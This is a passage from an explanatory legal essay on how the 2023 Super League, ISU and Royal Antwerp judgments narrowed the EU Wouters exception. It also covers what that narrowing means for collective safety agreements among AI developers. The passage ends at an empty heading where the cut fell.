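# The Wouters exception after the 2023 Super League, ISU and Royal Antwerp judgments, and what it leaves for AI safety rules

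## The EU cartel prohibition and the Wouters exception before December 2023

The Wouters exception is a doctrine of European Union (EU) competition law. It takes a rule agreed among businesses outside the EU's prohibition of cartels if the rule serves a legitimate public interest and restricts competition no more than necessary. It is named after a Dutch lawyer whose case against his own Bar led to the *Judgment of the Court of 19 February 2002* (2002) by the European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. The exception matters to companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) because they compete with one another but may also want to agree on safety rules, for instance to test models in a certain way before release or to hold back a dangerous one. The exception might take such rules outside EU cartel law. On 21 December 2023, the Court narrowed the exception in three sports cases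 known as *Super League*, *ISU* and *Royal Antwerp*. It held that the exception cannot apply to agreements that are harmful by their very nature, and it set conditions for private bodies that control access to a market.

In *AI & Antitrust*, Hua and Belfield (2021) examined fourteen forms of cooperation among AI companies and noted that EU competition law can reach any foreign company with activities or customers in the EU, even one without an office there. Fines go up to 10% of worldwide turnover, and private damages claims can far exceed the fine. Hua and Belfield thought legal uncertainty alone could deter companies from cooperating. They were fairly optimistic that careful drafting would avoid serious trouble, but they wrote more than two years before the sports judgments.

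### The prohibition and the order of questions

Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between undertakings, decisions by associations of undertakings, and concerted practices if they may affect trade between Member States and have as their object or effect the prevention, restriction or distortion of competition. Concerted practices are forms of coordination that fall short of an agreement. Older judgments refer to the provision as Article 85 or Article 81.

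An undertaking is any entity that carries on an economic activity, whatever its legal form and however it finances itself. This definition appears in paragraph 112 of the European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-333/21, European Superleague Company* (2023), the *Super League* judgment, which restates much of the basic law. Offering goods or services on a market counts as economic activity. An association of undertakings is a body that brings undertakings together, such as a trade association or a sports federation, and it need not carry on an economic activity itself. Under these definitions, a company that sells access to an AI model would be an undertaking, and an industry body of such companies would be an association of undertakings.

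Conduct can fall under Article 101(1) as a restriction of competition by object or by effect. A restriction by object is conduct so harmful to competition by its nature that nobody needs to examine its effects. The standard examples are agreements among competitors to fix prices, limit production capacity or share out customers, and the Court interprets the category strictly (*Super League*, paragraphs 161 to 163). Any other conduct is unlawful only if it restricts competition by effect. Establishing this requires defining the market, assessing how competition would have worked without the agreement, and showing an actual or potential restriction that is appreciable (paragraphs 169 and 170). For example, two bakeries that agree on the price of a loaf restrict competition by object. If they agree to share a delivery van, a challenger would have to show that the arrangement appreciably restricts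 competition in the bread market, or could do so. Parties can infringe the article even if they have no wish to restrict competition and pursue legitimate aims (paragraph 167).

A court first asks whether the parties are undertakings or an association of undertakings, and whether they have agreed or decided anything. It then examines the object of what they did, and considers the effects only if it finds no anticompetitive object (paragraph 159). If it finds a restriction by object or effect, the parties can still rely on Article 101(3), which exempts a restrictive agreement that meets four cumulative conditions, including efficiency gains shared with users. The parties must prove that those conditions are met (paragraph 191). The Wouters exception applies before Article 101(3), because a rule that qualifies for it does not infringe Article 101(1) and so needs no exemption.

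Article 102 separately prohibits the abuse of a dominant market position. It covers unilateral conduct by undertakings that dominate a market, alone or together, whereas Article 101 requires collaboration and applies whatever the parties' market position (paragraph 116). An undertaking may lawfully be dominant, but it may not use that position to keep rivals out by means other than competition on the merits, unless it can show that its conduct was objectively necessary or brought efficiencies that outweigh the harm and also benefit consumers. The same conduct can infringe both articles (paragraph 119). Both can apply to FIFA and UEFA, the world and European football bodies. They are undertakings because they sell their own competitions, and their rules are decisions of an association because their members are national associations that are themselves economically active (paragraph 115).

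### Two routes to the Court of Justice

Cases on the exception have reached the Court in two ways, and the route affects how much a judgment settles.

One is the preliminary ruling, in which a national court asks the Court of Justice how to interpret EU law and then decides the dispute itself. According to a note in the European Court of Justice's press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-333/21* (2023), the answer also binds other national courts that face a similar issue. *Wouters*, *Super League* and *Royal Antwerp* were all preliminary rulings. The Court works from the facts as the national court has described them and speaks of "rules such as those at issue", so that its findings can depend on checks the national court has yet to make. In *Super League*, for example, the Court spent a dozen paragraphs explaining how the football rules ought to be classified under Article 102, then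 left the classification to the court in Madrid (paragraph 150).

The other route starts with the European Commission, which enforces the competition rules. If the Commission finds a company in breach or rejects a complaint, the company or complainant can challenge the decision before the General Court (called the Court of First Instance until 2009). The General Court's judgment can be appealed to the Court of Justice, but only on points of law. If the appeal succeeds, the Court of Justice sets the judgment aside and either decides the case itself or sends it back to the General Court, according to a note in the European Court of Justice's press release *International Skating Union v Commission* (2023). No national court makes the final decision on this route. *ISU* and *Meca-Medina*, the 2006 anti-doping case, were both appeals.

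### Lawyers, accountants and swimmers

Mr Wouters was a member of the Amsterdam Bar and, from 1991, a partner in the tax consultancy of Arthur Andersen, a large international accountancy group. Late in 1994 he told the Rotterdam Bar that he meant to enrol there and practise under the Arthur Andersen name. The Bar's supervisory board objected because Arthur Andersen's tax consultants were in partnership with its accountants. A 1993 regulation adopted by the Bar of the Netherlands itself let lawyers form partnerships with notaries, tax consultants and patent agents, but not with accountants. Another Amsterdam lawyer, Mr Savelbergh, was refused a partnership with a Price Waterhouse company on the same grounds. Both went to court, and the Dutch Council of State referred nine questions to the Court of Justice.

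In *Wouters*, the Court rejected the Bar's first argument, that competition law did not apply to it because statute had created it as a public body with a public task. Lawyers are undertakings, the Court reasoned, because they sell services for a fee and bear the financial risk (paragraphs 48 and 49). The Bar was an association of undertakings because only lawyers elected and filled its governing bodies, and the statute did not tie its rules to specified public-interest criteria (paragraphs 61 to 64). If the State had defined those criteria and kept the final decision for itself, the rules would have remained State measures, outside the competition rules for undertakings (paragraph 68).

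The Bar also lost at first on whether its rule restricted competition. A joint firm of lawyers and accountants could offer business clients a one-stop shop, possibly at lower cost. The Court accepted that five firms dominated accountancy and that unlimited partnerships with them might have left fewer independent competitors in legal services. But measures less extreme than a total ban could have dealt with that, so the rule restricted competition (paragraph 94).

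In paragraph 97, however, the Court held that not every agreement or decision that restricts the parties' freedom of action falls within the prohibition. Whether a rule does so depends on its context and objectives, and on whether its restrictive effects are inherent in the pursuit of those objectives. Dutch lawyers owed their clients independence, freedom from conflicts of interest and strict secrecy. Dutch accountants certified accounts for the benefit of third parties and had no comparable duty of secrecy. The Bar could therefore reasonably consider that a lawyer might not be able to fulfil those duties in a firm that also audited the client's transactions, so the ban did not infringe Article 101(1), even though other Member States allowed such firms (paragraphs 105 to 110). Article 102 did not apply either, because the Bar carried on no economic activity of its own and its members were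 too varied and too loosely connected to dominate a market together.

The Court's review was lenient: it asked whether the Bar's view was reasonable and did not closely examine alternatives. The Bar already required separate files and archives when lawyers worked in partnership with other professions (paragraph 23), but the Court never considered whether the same precautions would have been enough for partnerships with accountants.

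The next leading case came from open-water swimming. David Meca-Medina and Igor Majcen finished first and second in a World Cup event in Brazil in January 1999 and tested positive for nandrolone, an anabolic substance. Because the human body can produce a little of it, the Olympic rules treated its presence in a man as doping only above 2 nanograms per millilitre of urine. Meca-Medina had 9.7 and Majcen 3.9. The international swimming federation suspended them for four years. Experiments then showed that eating certain foods, such as boar meat, could put an athlete over the limit, and the Court of Arbitration for Sport cut the suspension to two years.

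The swimmers complained to the Commission that the limit had no sound scientific basis and that the rules restricted competition. The Commission rejected the complaint. The Court of First Instance dismissed their challenge on the ground that anti-doping rules are purely sporting and so fall entirely outside competition law. The European Court of Justice set that ruling aside in *David Meca-Medina and Igor Majcen v Commission of the European Communities* (2006), holding that the sporting character of a rule does not by itself put it beyond Article 101 (paragraphs 31 to 33).

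The Court then decided the case itself, and the swimmers still lost. It applied the test from *Wouters* and added that the restrictive effects must be proportionate to the objectives (paragraph 42). Fair sport and athletes' health were legitimate objectives, and a doping ban needs penalties to work. Such rules could still go too far in where they draw the line for doping or how severely they punish it (paragraph 48). In the studies published at the time, average natural production was 20 times lower than the limit, and the highest recorded value was nearly a third lower than the limit. Nobody had established that most scientists in 1999 accepted that the boar-meat risk existed. The swimmers had not said where the limit should have been or argued that the penalties were excessive.

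The sports bodies faced closer scrutiny than the Dutch Bar had, but the procedure helped them. The swimmers were challenging a Commission decision, so they had to show that the Commission had made a manifest error. An association that relies on the exception in its own defence has to prove that it meets the conditions.

### The three conditions and their appeal

In paragraph 183 of *Super League* the Court drew this case law together. A rule falls outside Article 101(1) if it satisfies three conditions:

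1. It pursues a legitimate objective in the public interest that is not in itself anticompetitive.
2. The specific means it uses are genuinely necessary for that objective.
3. Any restriction of competition inherent in those means goes no further than necessary, and in particular does not eliminate all competition.

The exception is attractive because nobody has to prove an economic gain or show that customers receive a share of it. The Dutch Bar never had to establish that clients got cheaper or better advice, and the Court accepted that the ban deprived them of a useful service. Article 101(3) does require such proof, and the Court describes its conditions as "more stringent" (paragraph 189). In *Wouters*, the German Government warned that the whole body of professional regulation would come into question if national rules of this kind were valid only with a Commission exemption (paragraph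 55). The exception removes much of that worry. Not having to prove an economic gain would also help a collective safety rule, because its benefit may be that an accident does not happen, and the people it protects may never buy anything from the developers.

### Restrictions by object: an open point

The scope of the exception was much less clear. The Court of Justice had issued only six rulings on it by the end of 2023, according to Wolters Kluwer's *EU Court of Justice Delineates the Scope of the Wouters Exception*, a commentary by an author who had represented the complainants against the skating union. None had squarely settled whether the exception could apply to a restriction by object.

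*Wouters* could support either view. The challengers argued mainly that the rule had an anticompetitive object, and only in the alternative that it had an anticompetitive effect. They relied on the fact that in 1991, when the Bar received its first request for a partnership with an accountant, it hurriedly changed its regulation, and the head of the Bar compared such a partnership to the marriage of a mouse and an elephant. The Court found an "adverse effect on competition" and did not say whether the rule's object was also anticompetitive. Its reference to "consequential effects" in paragraph 97 suggests that the exception concerns restrictions by effect. But if the distinction between object and effect had mattered, the judges would probably have classified the rule before applying the exception.

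Two later rulings gave firmer support to the wider reading. In *API* (2014) and *CHEZ Elektro* (2017), the Court accepted that the exception might cover State measures that made private restrictions compulsory. *CHEZ Elektro* concerned minimum fees for Bulgarian lawyers, and price fixing is a standard example of a restriction by object. But the Court wrote that legislation giving force to an association's decision with "the object or effect of restricting competition" did not necessarily fall within the prohibition. The Commission took a similar line in its 2017 decision against the skating union. According to the Wolters Kluwer account, it treated the apparent anticompetitive object as one factor in assessing proportionality and did not rule out the exception because of it.

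The main authority on the other side was *Lupin*, in which the General Court refused to apply the exception to a patent settlement because the settlement aimed to keep a competitor off the market. Regulators were noncommittal. In draft guidelines, the Dutch competition authority did not rule out that companies could use the exception for sustainability agreements, but found the doctrine "still insufficiently clear". The Commission mentioned the exception in a footnote to its revised guidelines on cooperation between competitors.

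The wording of the judgments better supported the wider reading. In December 2023 the Court excluded restrictions by object from the exception, but cited *CHEZ Elektro* in support. The EU law scholar Stephen Weatherill replied in a comment beneath the Wolters Kluwer post that the limit "was invented on 21 December" and asked why the Court could not admit that it had changed its mind.

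## The three disputes and their outcomes

A Grand Chamber of fifteen judges decided all three cases. *Super League* and *ISU* concerned sports bodies that could refuse permission to rival competition organisers. *Royal Antwerp* concerned limits on which players a football club may select.

### Super League

In 2021, anyone who wanted to start a European competition for football clubs needed permission from bodies that already ran such competitions. According to paragraphs 3 to 22 of *Super League*, FIFA's statutes banned international matches and competitions that lacked prior approval from FIFA, the continental confederation or the national associations. Clubs from different countries needed UEFA's consent to form any alliance. Teams and players inside the system could not play against outsiders without approval. More than 200 national associations belonged to FIFA and more than 50 to UEFA,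 and each had to make its clubs and players comply. A newcomer would therefore have struggled to find good teams free to take part.

Twelve clubs (Real Madrid, Barcelona, Atlético Madrid, three from Italy and six from England) set up the European Superleague Company to run a new competition. Between 12 and 15 clubs would be permanent members, and others would have to qualify. The bank JP Morgan undertook to provide a bridging loan of up to about €4 billion. The founding agreement depended on FIFA or UEFA recognising the competition, or on a court or public authority protecting the clubs' right to keep playing in their existing leagues and cups (paragraph 27).

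The Super League was unlikely to be recognised. On 21 January 2021, responding to press rumours, FIFA and the six continental confederations had announced that they would not recognise such a league and would exclude any club or player who joined it from their competitions. On 18 April, UEFA, the English, Spanish and Italian associations and several leagues went further, saying that the clubs would be banned from every other domestic, European and world competition and that their players might lose the chance to play for their countries.

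The company sued FIFA and UEFA in the Commercial Court in Madrid. On 19 and 20 April the court accepted the case and, without hearing the other side, ordered FIFA and UEFA not to obstruct the project or threaten penalties while the case was pending. On 11 May it referred six questions to the Court of Justice. In its view, FIFA and UEFA were both "legislature and party", because they regulated a market in which they also sold their own competitions, and no criteria or procedures limited their discretion (paragraphs 39 and 43).

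FIFA, UEFA and three governments objected that the questions were inadmissible. One argument was that the dispute was hypothetical, since nobody had submitted a proper application for approval and the plan was still vague. The Court disagreed and answered all six questions. It accepted that football may have a prior approval rule, because competitions need common rules and a shared calendar (paragraphs 144 and 145). But FIFA and UEFA could not hold an unrestricted power to keep competitors out. If their powers over approval, participation and sanctions were not bound by the framework requirements, the rules infringed Article 102 and restricted competition by object under Article 101(1) (paragraphs 147, 148 and 178). The Wouters exception could not justify them (paragraph 188). The public threats against the clubs were unlawful too, because making them was a way of applying those rules (paragraph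 181). In its formal answers, the Court added that the approval rules breached the freedom to provide services if they lacked such a framework.

The Court's findings concerned the rules, not the Super League itself. The Madrid court had not asked whether the project complied with EU law, and the Court did not rule on that "one way or another" (paragraph 80). The twelve clubs therefore gained no right to hold their competition. If UEFA adopted approval rules that met the framework requirements, it could still lawfully reject a project that did not satisfy those rules.

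### International Skating Union

The International Skating Union (ISU), a private association based in Switzerland, is the only federation that the International Olympic Committee recognises for figure skating and speed skating. It oversees the national associations and also organises events, including the European and World Championships. Other organisers needed its authorisation to hold an international competition. Its eligibility rules determined which athletes could compete, and it could penalise those who skated in unauthorised competitions. Athletes could challenge its decisions only before the Court of Arbitration for Sport in Lausanne.

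Two professional skaters complained to the Commission, which ruled against the ISU on 8 December 2017. The Commission classified the ISU's authorisation and eligibility rules as a restriction of competition by object. The rules prevented professional skaters from taking part freely in events run by rival organisers, who needed skaters to hold those events. The Commission imposed no fine but ordered the ISU to end the infringement or face periodic penalty payments. It also found that the ISU's arbitration rules made the infringement worse, because they denied skaters effective judicial review under EU competition law.

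The ISU challenged the decision before the General Court, which on 16 December 2020 upheld the findings on authorisation and eligibility but annulled those on arbitration. The ISU then appealed to the Court of Justice against the classification of its rules as a restriction by object. The two skaters and the European Elite Athletes Association cross-appealed to have the arbitration findings restored.

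The ISU lost on both points. According to the Court's summary of the case, *International Skating Union v European Commission and Others* (2023), the judges agreed with the General Court that no specific objective verifiably justified the rules. The ISU could accept or refuse competitions without transparent, objective and non-discriminatory criteria, and no criteria ensured that its penalties for athletes were objective and proportionate (the summary cites paragraphs 131 to 136, 145 and 146 of the judgment). The Court also upheld the cross-appeal and dismissed the ISU's challenge to the arbitration findings, so the 2017 decision stood in full.

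### Royal Antwerp

The rules in *Royal Antwerp* limited how clubs could put together their teams, not who could organise competitions. A club in a UEFA competition may list up to 25 players, at least eight of whom must be "home-grown". According to Voetbalnieuws, in *'Bom' op Belgisch voetbal wordt sisser*, a home-grown player has spent at least three seasons between the ages of 15 and 21 with clubs in the country, and four of the eight must have spent those seasons at the club itself. The Belgian football association had a similar quota for its own competitions, but all eight could have spent those seasons at other Belgian clubs. It also required at least six home-grown players on the team sheet for each match.

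A club with a full list of 25 can therefore include at most 17 players who trained elsewhere. The rules depend on where a player trained, not his nationality, but they can still disadvantage foreign players because those who grew up abroad are less likely to qualify. UEFA had developed its rules since 2005, partly to stop wealthy clubs from hoarding players from across Europe, according to the Associated Press report *European court set to study soccer's homegrown player quotas* (Fox Sports, 2021).

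Lior Refaelov, an Israeli international who played for Royal Antwerp, challenged the quotas in 2020 before the Belgian Court of Arbitration for Sport. The club joined him, and they lost. They then asked the French-speaking Court of First Instance in Brussels to overturn the award. They argued that the quotas breached Article 101 by restricting recruitment, and Article 45 of the Treaty, which gives workers the right to move freely within the EU. On 15 October 2021 the Brussels court referred the case to the Court of Justice.

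The Court's answer consisted largely of conditions. The operative part, reprinted in *Sentencia Royal Antwerp de 21 de diciembre de 2023* (2024), has three points:

1. The quotas are contrary to Article 101(1) if they may affect trade between Member States and restrict competition between clubs by object or effect. If they do so only by effect, the football bodies can still show that the quotas pursue legitimate objectives and are strictly necessary for them.
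2. Quotas that infringe Article 101(1) can still qualify for an exemption, but only on the usual conditions of Article 101(3).
3. The Belgian quotas are contrary to Article 45 unless they encourage clubs to recruit and train young local players in a consistent and systematic way, and go no further than necessary.

The Court did not say whether the quotas were a restriction by object. The headline of its press release, *Football* (2023), stated only that the rules "could be contrary to EU law", and the text left that for the national court to verify.

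### How firm the three findings are

The Court made its firmest finding in *ISU*, where it confirmed that the rules under review infringed Article 101. It was reviewing a decision on particular rules, with the facts already established. Its confirmation decided the case, because the ISU had not disputed that it was an association of undertakings or challenged on appeal the finding that its rules failed the conditions of Article 101(3).

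In *Super League* the law was equally clear, but the Court of Justice relied on the Madrid court's description of the approval rules as lacking any framework (paragraph 174), and the Madrid court still had to verify that description. FIFA and UEFA could also still try to prove that their rules deserved an exemption. They had little chance, because the Court observed that the rules enabled them to prevent all competition in the market, which would by itself rule out the exemption (paragraphs 207 and 208). If the Madrid court confirmed its description, it would have found it hard to decide in favour of FIFA and UEFA.

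*Royal Antwerp* gave much less guidance on the outcome, because the Court's answer left the Brussels court free to find a restriction by object or only by effect. The football bodies could rely on Article 101(3) in either case, but on the Wouters exception only if the restriction was not by object. The judgment sets out which questions to ask about rules that limit how members compete. *ISU* and *Super League* show how the Court answers those questions when a body has unrestricted power over access to a market.

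Under Article 165 of the Treaty, the EU must take account of the specific characteristics of sport. The Court held that this article only allows the EU to support and supplement national action, and does not exempt sport from the competition rules or require special treatment under them (*Super League*, paragraphs 99 to 101). A sport's particular features can matter only within the ordinary tests of Article 101, so the same tests can apply to associations in other industries, including one formed by AI developers.

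### Madrid: a win for the organisers, but no Super League

The Madrid Commercial Court followed the Court of Justice's guidance and ruled in 2024 that FIFA and UEFA had abused their dominant position, according to Iberian Lawyer's *Madrid Court condemns FIFA and UEFA. Clifford Chance at the front line*. Saleh (2025), in *Real Madrid seek ‘substantial damages’ from UEFA over Super League ruling*, dates the decision to May. In a statement quoted by Front Office Sports, UEFA stressed that the judge had not approved the Super League project, saying that she regarded it as long abandoned and would not rule on abstract projects. This is UEFA's own account, but it fits the Court of Justice's distinction between the rules and the project.

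UEFA, the Spanish football federation and the Spanish league LaLiga appealed. On 29 October 2025 the Provincial Court of Madrid dismissed all three appeals and ordered the appellants to pay costs, as the sports law site IUSPORT reported in *La justicia española pone límites a la UEFA*. They had 20 days to appeal to the Spanish Supreme Court.

Real Madrid announced that it would seek damages. The club and A22 Sports Management, the company promoting the Super League, wanted more than $4 billion, according to theScore's *Real Madrid, Super League seek over $4B in damages from UEFA*.

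UEFA replied that the judgment did not affect its current authorisation rules, adopted in 2022 and updated in 2024, according to beIN Sports' *Real Madrid seeking compensation from UEFA in Super League*. The Court of Justice had answered questions the Madrid court sent in May 2021, before those rules existed. Its judgment therefore sets the standard for the newer rules but does not decide whether they meet it.

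The Super League's organisers won in Luxembourg and twice in Madrid, but the project ended by agreement without a competition taking place. Barcelona withdrew on 7 February 2026, according to Football Legal's *Super League* (2026). Four days later, Real Madrid, UEFA and the association European Football Clubs announced an agreement of principles. Real Madrid said the agreement would also resolve the parties' legal disputes over the Super League, but only once they had put the principles into effect. The Associated Press noted in *Real Madrid and UEFA reach agreement that formally ends divisive Super League* (Lethbridge Herald, 2026) that no new clubs had publicly joined the project since the 2023 ruling.

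### Brussels: the quotas survive

The Brussels court took almost three years to decide *Royal Antwerp* after the Luxembourg ruling. It scheduled hearings for 10 and 11 September 2026. *Royal Antwerp asks Brussels judge to scrap UEFA home-grown player rules* (Crofts, 2026) reported that the club and Refaelov asked the court to strike down the quotas, which they said condemned Belgian players and clubs to smaller markets. They also argued that the rules made the larger clubs stronger.

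On 23 October 2026 the court ruled against them. Gallagher (2026), in *Homegrown player rules survive Royal Antwerp legal challenge*, reports that the judges regarded training young local players as a legitimate public-interest objective. They did not accept that the quotas necessarily made competition between clubs less balanced. In their view the rules were meant to make clubs compete "by their ability to develop new talent rather than by their financial capacity". The judges acknowledged that the quotas might inherently restrict competition, but found that the quotas went no further than necessary and did not disproportionately restrict foreign players who wanted to work in Belgium.

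The classification of the quotas was crucial because the Wouters exception is not open to restrictions by object. Darren Bailey, a consultant at the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys, told Gallagher that the court had analysed the rules' effects on football in detail and concluded that they were not a restriction by object. He called this "a notable shift of approach to recent cases" and said that it allowed the football authorities to defend the quotas as necessary and proportionate. Bailey welcomed the result, but the court's reported reasoning supports his description, because the judges applied the third condition of the exception. The decision comes from a national court of first instance and does not bind courts in other Member States, but it shows that a rule limiting how competitors recruit can survive under the exception after December 2023.

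## Why the exception cannot save a restriction by object

The Court of Justice explained in six paragraphs of *Super League* why the Wouters exception does not apply to restrictions by object, and it presented this limit as existing law. The explanation lacks detail in places, and commentators have accused the Court of changing the law without admitting it.

### The argument step by step

In paragraphs 183 to 188 the Court of Justice of the European Union (2023) reasoned as follows:

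1. Some restrictive rules fall outside Article 101(1) because they meet the three conditions of the Wouters exception (paragraph 183), as the anti-doping limit in *Meca-Medina* did (paragraph 184).
2. This exception does not cover conduct that by its very nature infringes Article 102, whichever legitimate objectives its authors rely on (paragraph 185).
3. Under Article 101(1), too, it is not decisive that the parties had no wish to restrict competition or that they pursued legitimate aims (paragraph 186).
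4. Courts must interpret Articles 101 and 102 consistently (paragraph 186).
5. The exception therefore does not cover restrictions by object either. A court must classify the conduct first, and may turn to the exception only if it finds no anticompetitive object (paragraph 186).
6. A restriction by object can escape the prohibition only if it meets all the conditions of Article 101(3) (paragraph 187).
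7. On the Madrid court's description, the football approval rules were restrictions by object, so the exception did not apply to them (paragraph 188).

The matching passage in *ISU* is paragraphs 111 to 114. There the Court of Justice of the European Union left out Article 102, which the Commission had not applied to the skating union. It also left out the remarks on legitimate aims and consistency, leaving only the conclusion and a list of earlier judgments. In paragraph 113 the Court still wrote that the exception "does not apply either" to restrictions by object, although "either" refers to nothing earlier in the passage. In *Royal Antwerp* the limit appears in the first point of the operative part.

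The remark about legitimate aims does not fully support the conclusion the Court drew from it. A court can find a restriction by object despite good intentions, as was settled long before 2023. But aims can be decisive under Article 101(1) when the exception applies. The Dutch Bar's ban on partnerships with accountants, for example, restricted competition but was lawful because of its purpose. The remark therefore leaves open whether the exception can save a restriction after a court has classified it as a restriction by object.

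The appeal to consistency is more useful to the Court, but it only extends a conclusion about Article 102 to Article 101. It therefore fails unless the exception was already closed to conduct that by its nature infringes Article 102. In paragraph 128 of *ISU*, the Court also accepted that a consistent reading has to respect the specific characteristics of each article. One of these, the written exemption in Article 101, helps the Court's case because it leaves a defence for parties who cannot use the exception.

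### What the earlier cases had decided

Much therefore depends on the precedents. For Article 102, the Court wrote that the limit was "already implicitly but necessarily apparent" from *MOTOE* (2008), where Greek law let a motorcycling body that staged its own races decide whether anyone else could stage one. The Court held that such a power infringes Article 102 by its very existence unless it is subject to restrictions, obligations and review.

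The Court of Justice did not mention *Wouters* in *MOTOE*, but according to the Wolters Kluwer commentary, it is difficult to see how that omission limits the exception. The Court had never applied the exception to unilateral conduct before *MOTOE*, so it had little reason to discuss the exception there. The commentary also considers whether the limit might come from the doctrine of ancillary restraints. That doctrine permits a restriction if a lawful main transaction could not work without it, as when the seller of a business promises not to compete with the buyer for a time. It does not protect a restriction if the main transaction is itself anticompetitive. But the Court had never tied the *Wouters* exception to this doctrine, and *MOTOE* involved no main transaction.

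For Article 101, the Court cited *OTOC* (2013), *API* (2014) and *CHEZ Elektro* (2017). *OTOC* concerned the professional body of Portuguese chartered accountants, which regulated the training its members had to take and also sold training itself. The Court treated this as a restriction by effect (paragraph 69) and only then turned to the conditions of the exception, the order it later required in *Super League*. Because the case was about effects, the Court had no occasion to decide whether the exception could apply to a restriction by object.

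*API* is harder for the Court to rely on. Italian law required customers to pay road hauliers at least a minimum operating cost set by a body made up mainly of trade representatives. Defenders of this price floor argued that underpaid hauliers neglect safety. The Court examined that argument under the conditions of the exception and rejected it because the price floor went further than road safety required. If price fixing could never qualify for the exception, the Court would not have needed to examine the safety argument.

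In *Consiglio Nazionale dei Geologi* (2013), which the Court did not cite on this point in *Super League*, the Court considered a code of conduct for Italian geologists that made the dignity of the profession a criterion for setting fees. It again set out the conditions of the exception and left the Italian court to apply them (paragraphs 53 and 54). It did much the same in *CHEZ Elektro*, on minimum fees for Bulgarian lawyers, where it referred to a decision with "the object or effect of restricting competition" (paragraph 53).

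The Court did not uphold anything it had classified as a restriction by object under the exception in any of these cases, but it also did not refuse the exception because of that classification. The fee and tariff cases suggest that it considered the exception available for restrictions by object, because those cases concerned the kind of conduct that competition lawyers most readily classify that way.

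### The route Advocate General Rantos proposed

An Advocate General is a member of the Court who proposes a solution before the judges decide, but the proposal does not bind them. Athanasios Rantos gave his opinions on *Super League* and *ISU* in December 2022, and the Court departed from him on the exception in both cases.

In his *ISU* opinion, Rantos treated the exception as separate from the choice between object and effect. Once a court had found that a measure was capable of restricting competition, it could go straight to the exception "without necessarily reaching an express finding" on object or effect (point 40). He cited paragraph 110 of *Wouters*, paragraphs 43 and 49 of *API* and paragraphs 51 and 57 of *CHEZ Elektro* as authority. A year later the Court cited three of those paragraphs (49 of *API* and 51 and 57 of *CHEZ Elektro*) for the opposite proposition, that classification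 must come first.

Rantos also doubted that the rules in either case had an anticompetitive object. In the football case (*Opinion of Advocate General Rantos*, 2022), he accepted that FIFA and UEFA might lack clear approval criteria, but regarded this only as an indication of restrictive effects, which an in-depth analysis would have to confirm (point 73). The clubs could legally have started a competition outside the UEFA system, and UEFA's rules stood in their way mainly because the clubs also wanted to stay inside it (point 76).

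Rantos then applied the exception, which he called the doctrine of "regulatory ancillary restraints". He concluded that FIFA and UEFA could refuse to recognise an essentially closed league in order to protect three principles of European football: participation based on results, equal opportunities and financial solidarity (point 110).

In the skating case he found that the General Court had erred by inferring an anticompetitive object partly from the fact that the authorisation rules went further than necessary. In his view, a disproportionate rule fails to qualify for the exception, but that failure does not make it a restriction by object. The rule must then go through the ordinary analysis of object and effect (points 96 and 97). He proposed sending the case back so that the General Court could examine the effects.

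The Court rejected Advocate General Rantos's classification in both cases and his order of questions. Yet parts of his account point towards the Court's view that the exception cannot save a restriction by object. He wrote that an ancillary restraint must serve a main transaction "which is not itself anticompetitive" (*Super League* opinion, point 90). He also thought that a restriction by object would probably be disproportionate by its nature (*ISU* opinion, point 96). Under his approach, whoever imposed such a restriction would usually lose, but could at least try to show that their case was different.

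### Bulgarian lawyers' fees again

The Court of Justice applied the new rule outside sport within five weeks. Bulgarian law let the governing council of the Bar set minimum fees for lawyers and barred courts from ordering a losing party to reimburse the winner's fees at less than those amounts. The Sofia District Court was unsure how to apply the earlier judgment in *CHEZ Elektro* and referred a new case in July 2022. One issue was whether the exception could apply to a restriction by object.

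In *Em akaunt BG*, decided on 25 January 2024, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that minimum fees set by a lawyers' association and made compulsory by legislation were price fixing among competitors and restricted competition by object. The aim of protecting the quality of legal services could not bring the fees within the Wouters exception, and national courts had to refuse to apply the legislation. A week earlier, the Court had also classified minimum fees for Lithuanian notaries as a restriction by object, according to a newsletter from the law firm Hengeler Mueller (2024).

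The Court had to explain why it had told the same Sofia court in 2017 to consider the exception. In paragraph 34 of *Em akaunt BG*, which Weatherill quotes in his comment on the Wolters Kluwer post, the Court wrote that it had mentioned *Wouters* only in case the national court found a decision that restricted competition by effect alone. The Court could not classify the fees in 2017 because it lacked information about their overall context.

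Weatherill called this "a shameless re-writing of the earlier judgment". The missing information explains why the Court sent the case back to Sofia, but not why it wrote "object or effect" in paragraph 53 of *CHEZ Elektro*. Those words made the exception available for restrictions by object as well as by effect, even if the Court meant to offer it only for effects.

Weatherill also noted that under the EU rules on free movement, a State can justify price regulation by wider public objectives, as in *Cipolla* (2006), which concerned lawyers' fees in Italy. But after *Em akaunt BG*, an association that fixes minimum fees cannot rely on the same kind of objective under the Wouters exception.

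### The reason given in *Diarra*

The Court did not explain in *Super League* why the exception cannot save a restriction by object, but it did so on 4 October 2024 in *FIFA*, usually known as *Diarra*. The case concerned the footballer Lassana Diarra, whose contract with a Moscow club had ended in a dispute. Under FIFA's transfer rules, a club that signed a player in his situation could become jointly liable for compensation to his old club and could be banned from registering new players. The Court found that these rules restricted competition between clubs by object. In paragraph 150 it explained that the exception does not cover such conduct because the harm to competition is too great for the conduct to be justified and proportionate.

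This argument suits the exception better than the one from Article 102, because the exception is itself a test of proportionality. It is also close to point 96 of Rantos's *ISU* opinion, although he wrote only that a restriction by object was likely to be disproportionate, and the Court made that a fixed rule.

The reason is itself open to question, because proportionality normally weighs harm against the importance of the aim. In *ROGON*, a case on German rules for football agents, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2026) wrote that whether restrictive effects are proportionate depends on the nature of the objectives pursued (paragraph 55). On that view, the degree of harm alone cannot settle whether a restriction is proportionate.

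A restriction by object can still qualify for exemption under Article 101(3), but only if it is indispensable and brings gains that make up for the harm (*Super League*, paragraphs 190 and 192). The Court calls these conditions more stringent than those of the *Wouters* exception. If some restrictions by object can meet the stricter test, the harm they cause cannot always be too great to justify.

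The rule makes more sense as a requirement for stronger proof. In *Wouters*, the Dutch Bar only had to show that it could reasonably consider its ban necessary. Under Article 101(3), football bodies must establish that their aims translate into "genuine, quantifiable efficiency gains" (*Super League*, paragraph 196). It is reasonable to require more proof from parties whose conduct is by its nature likely to do serious damage.

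The same requirement would apply to a collective safety rule. If a court classified the rule as a restriction by object, the developers could not invoke the exception by arguing that the rule prevented a disaster, however grave the danger. They would have to present that benefit as an efficiency gain under Article 101(3) and show that users receive a fair share of it.

### *ROGON* and the old fee cases

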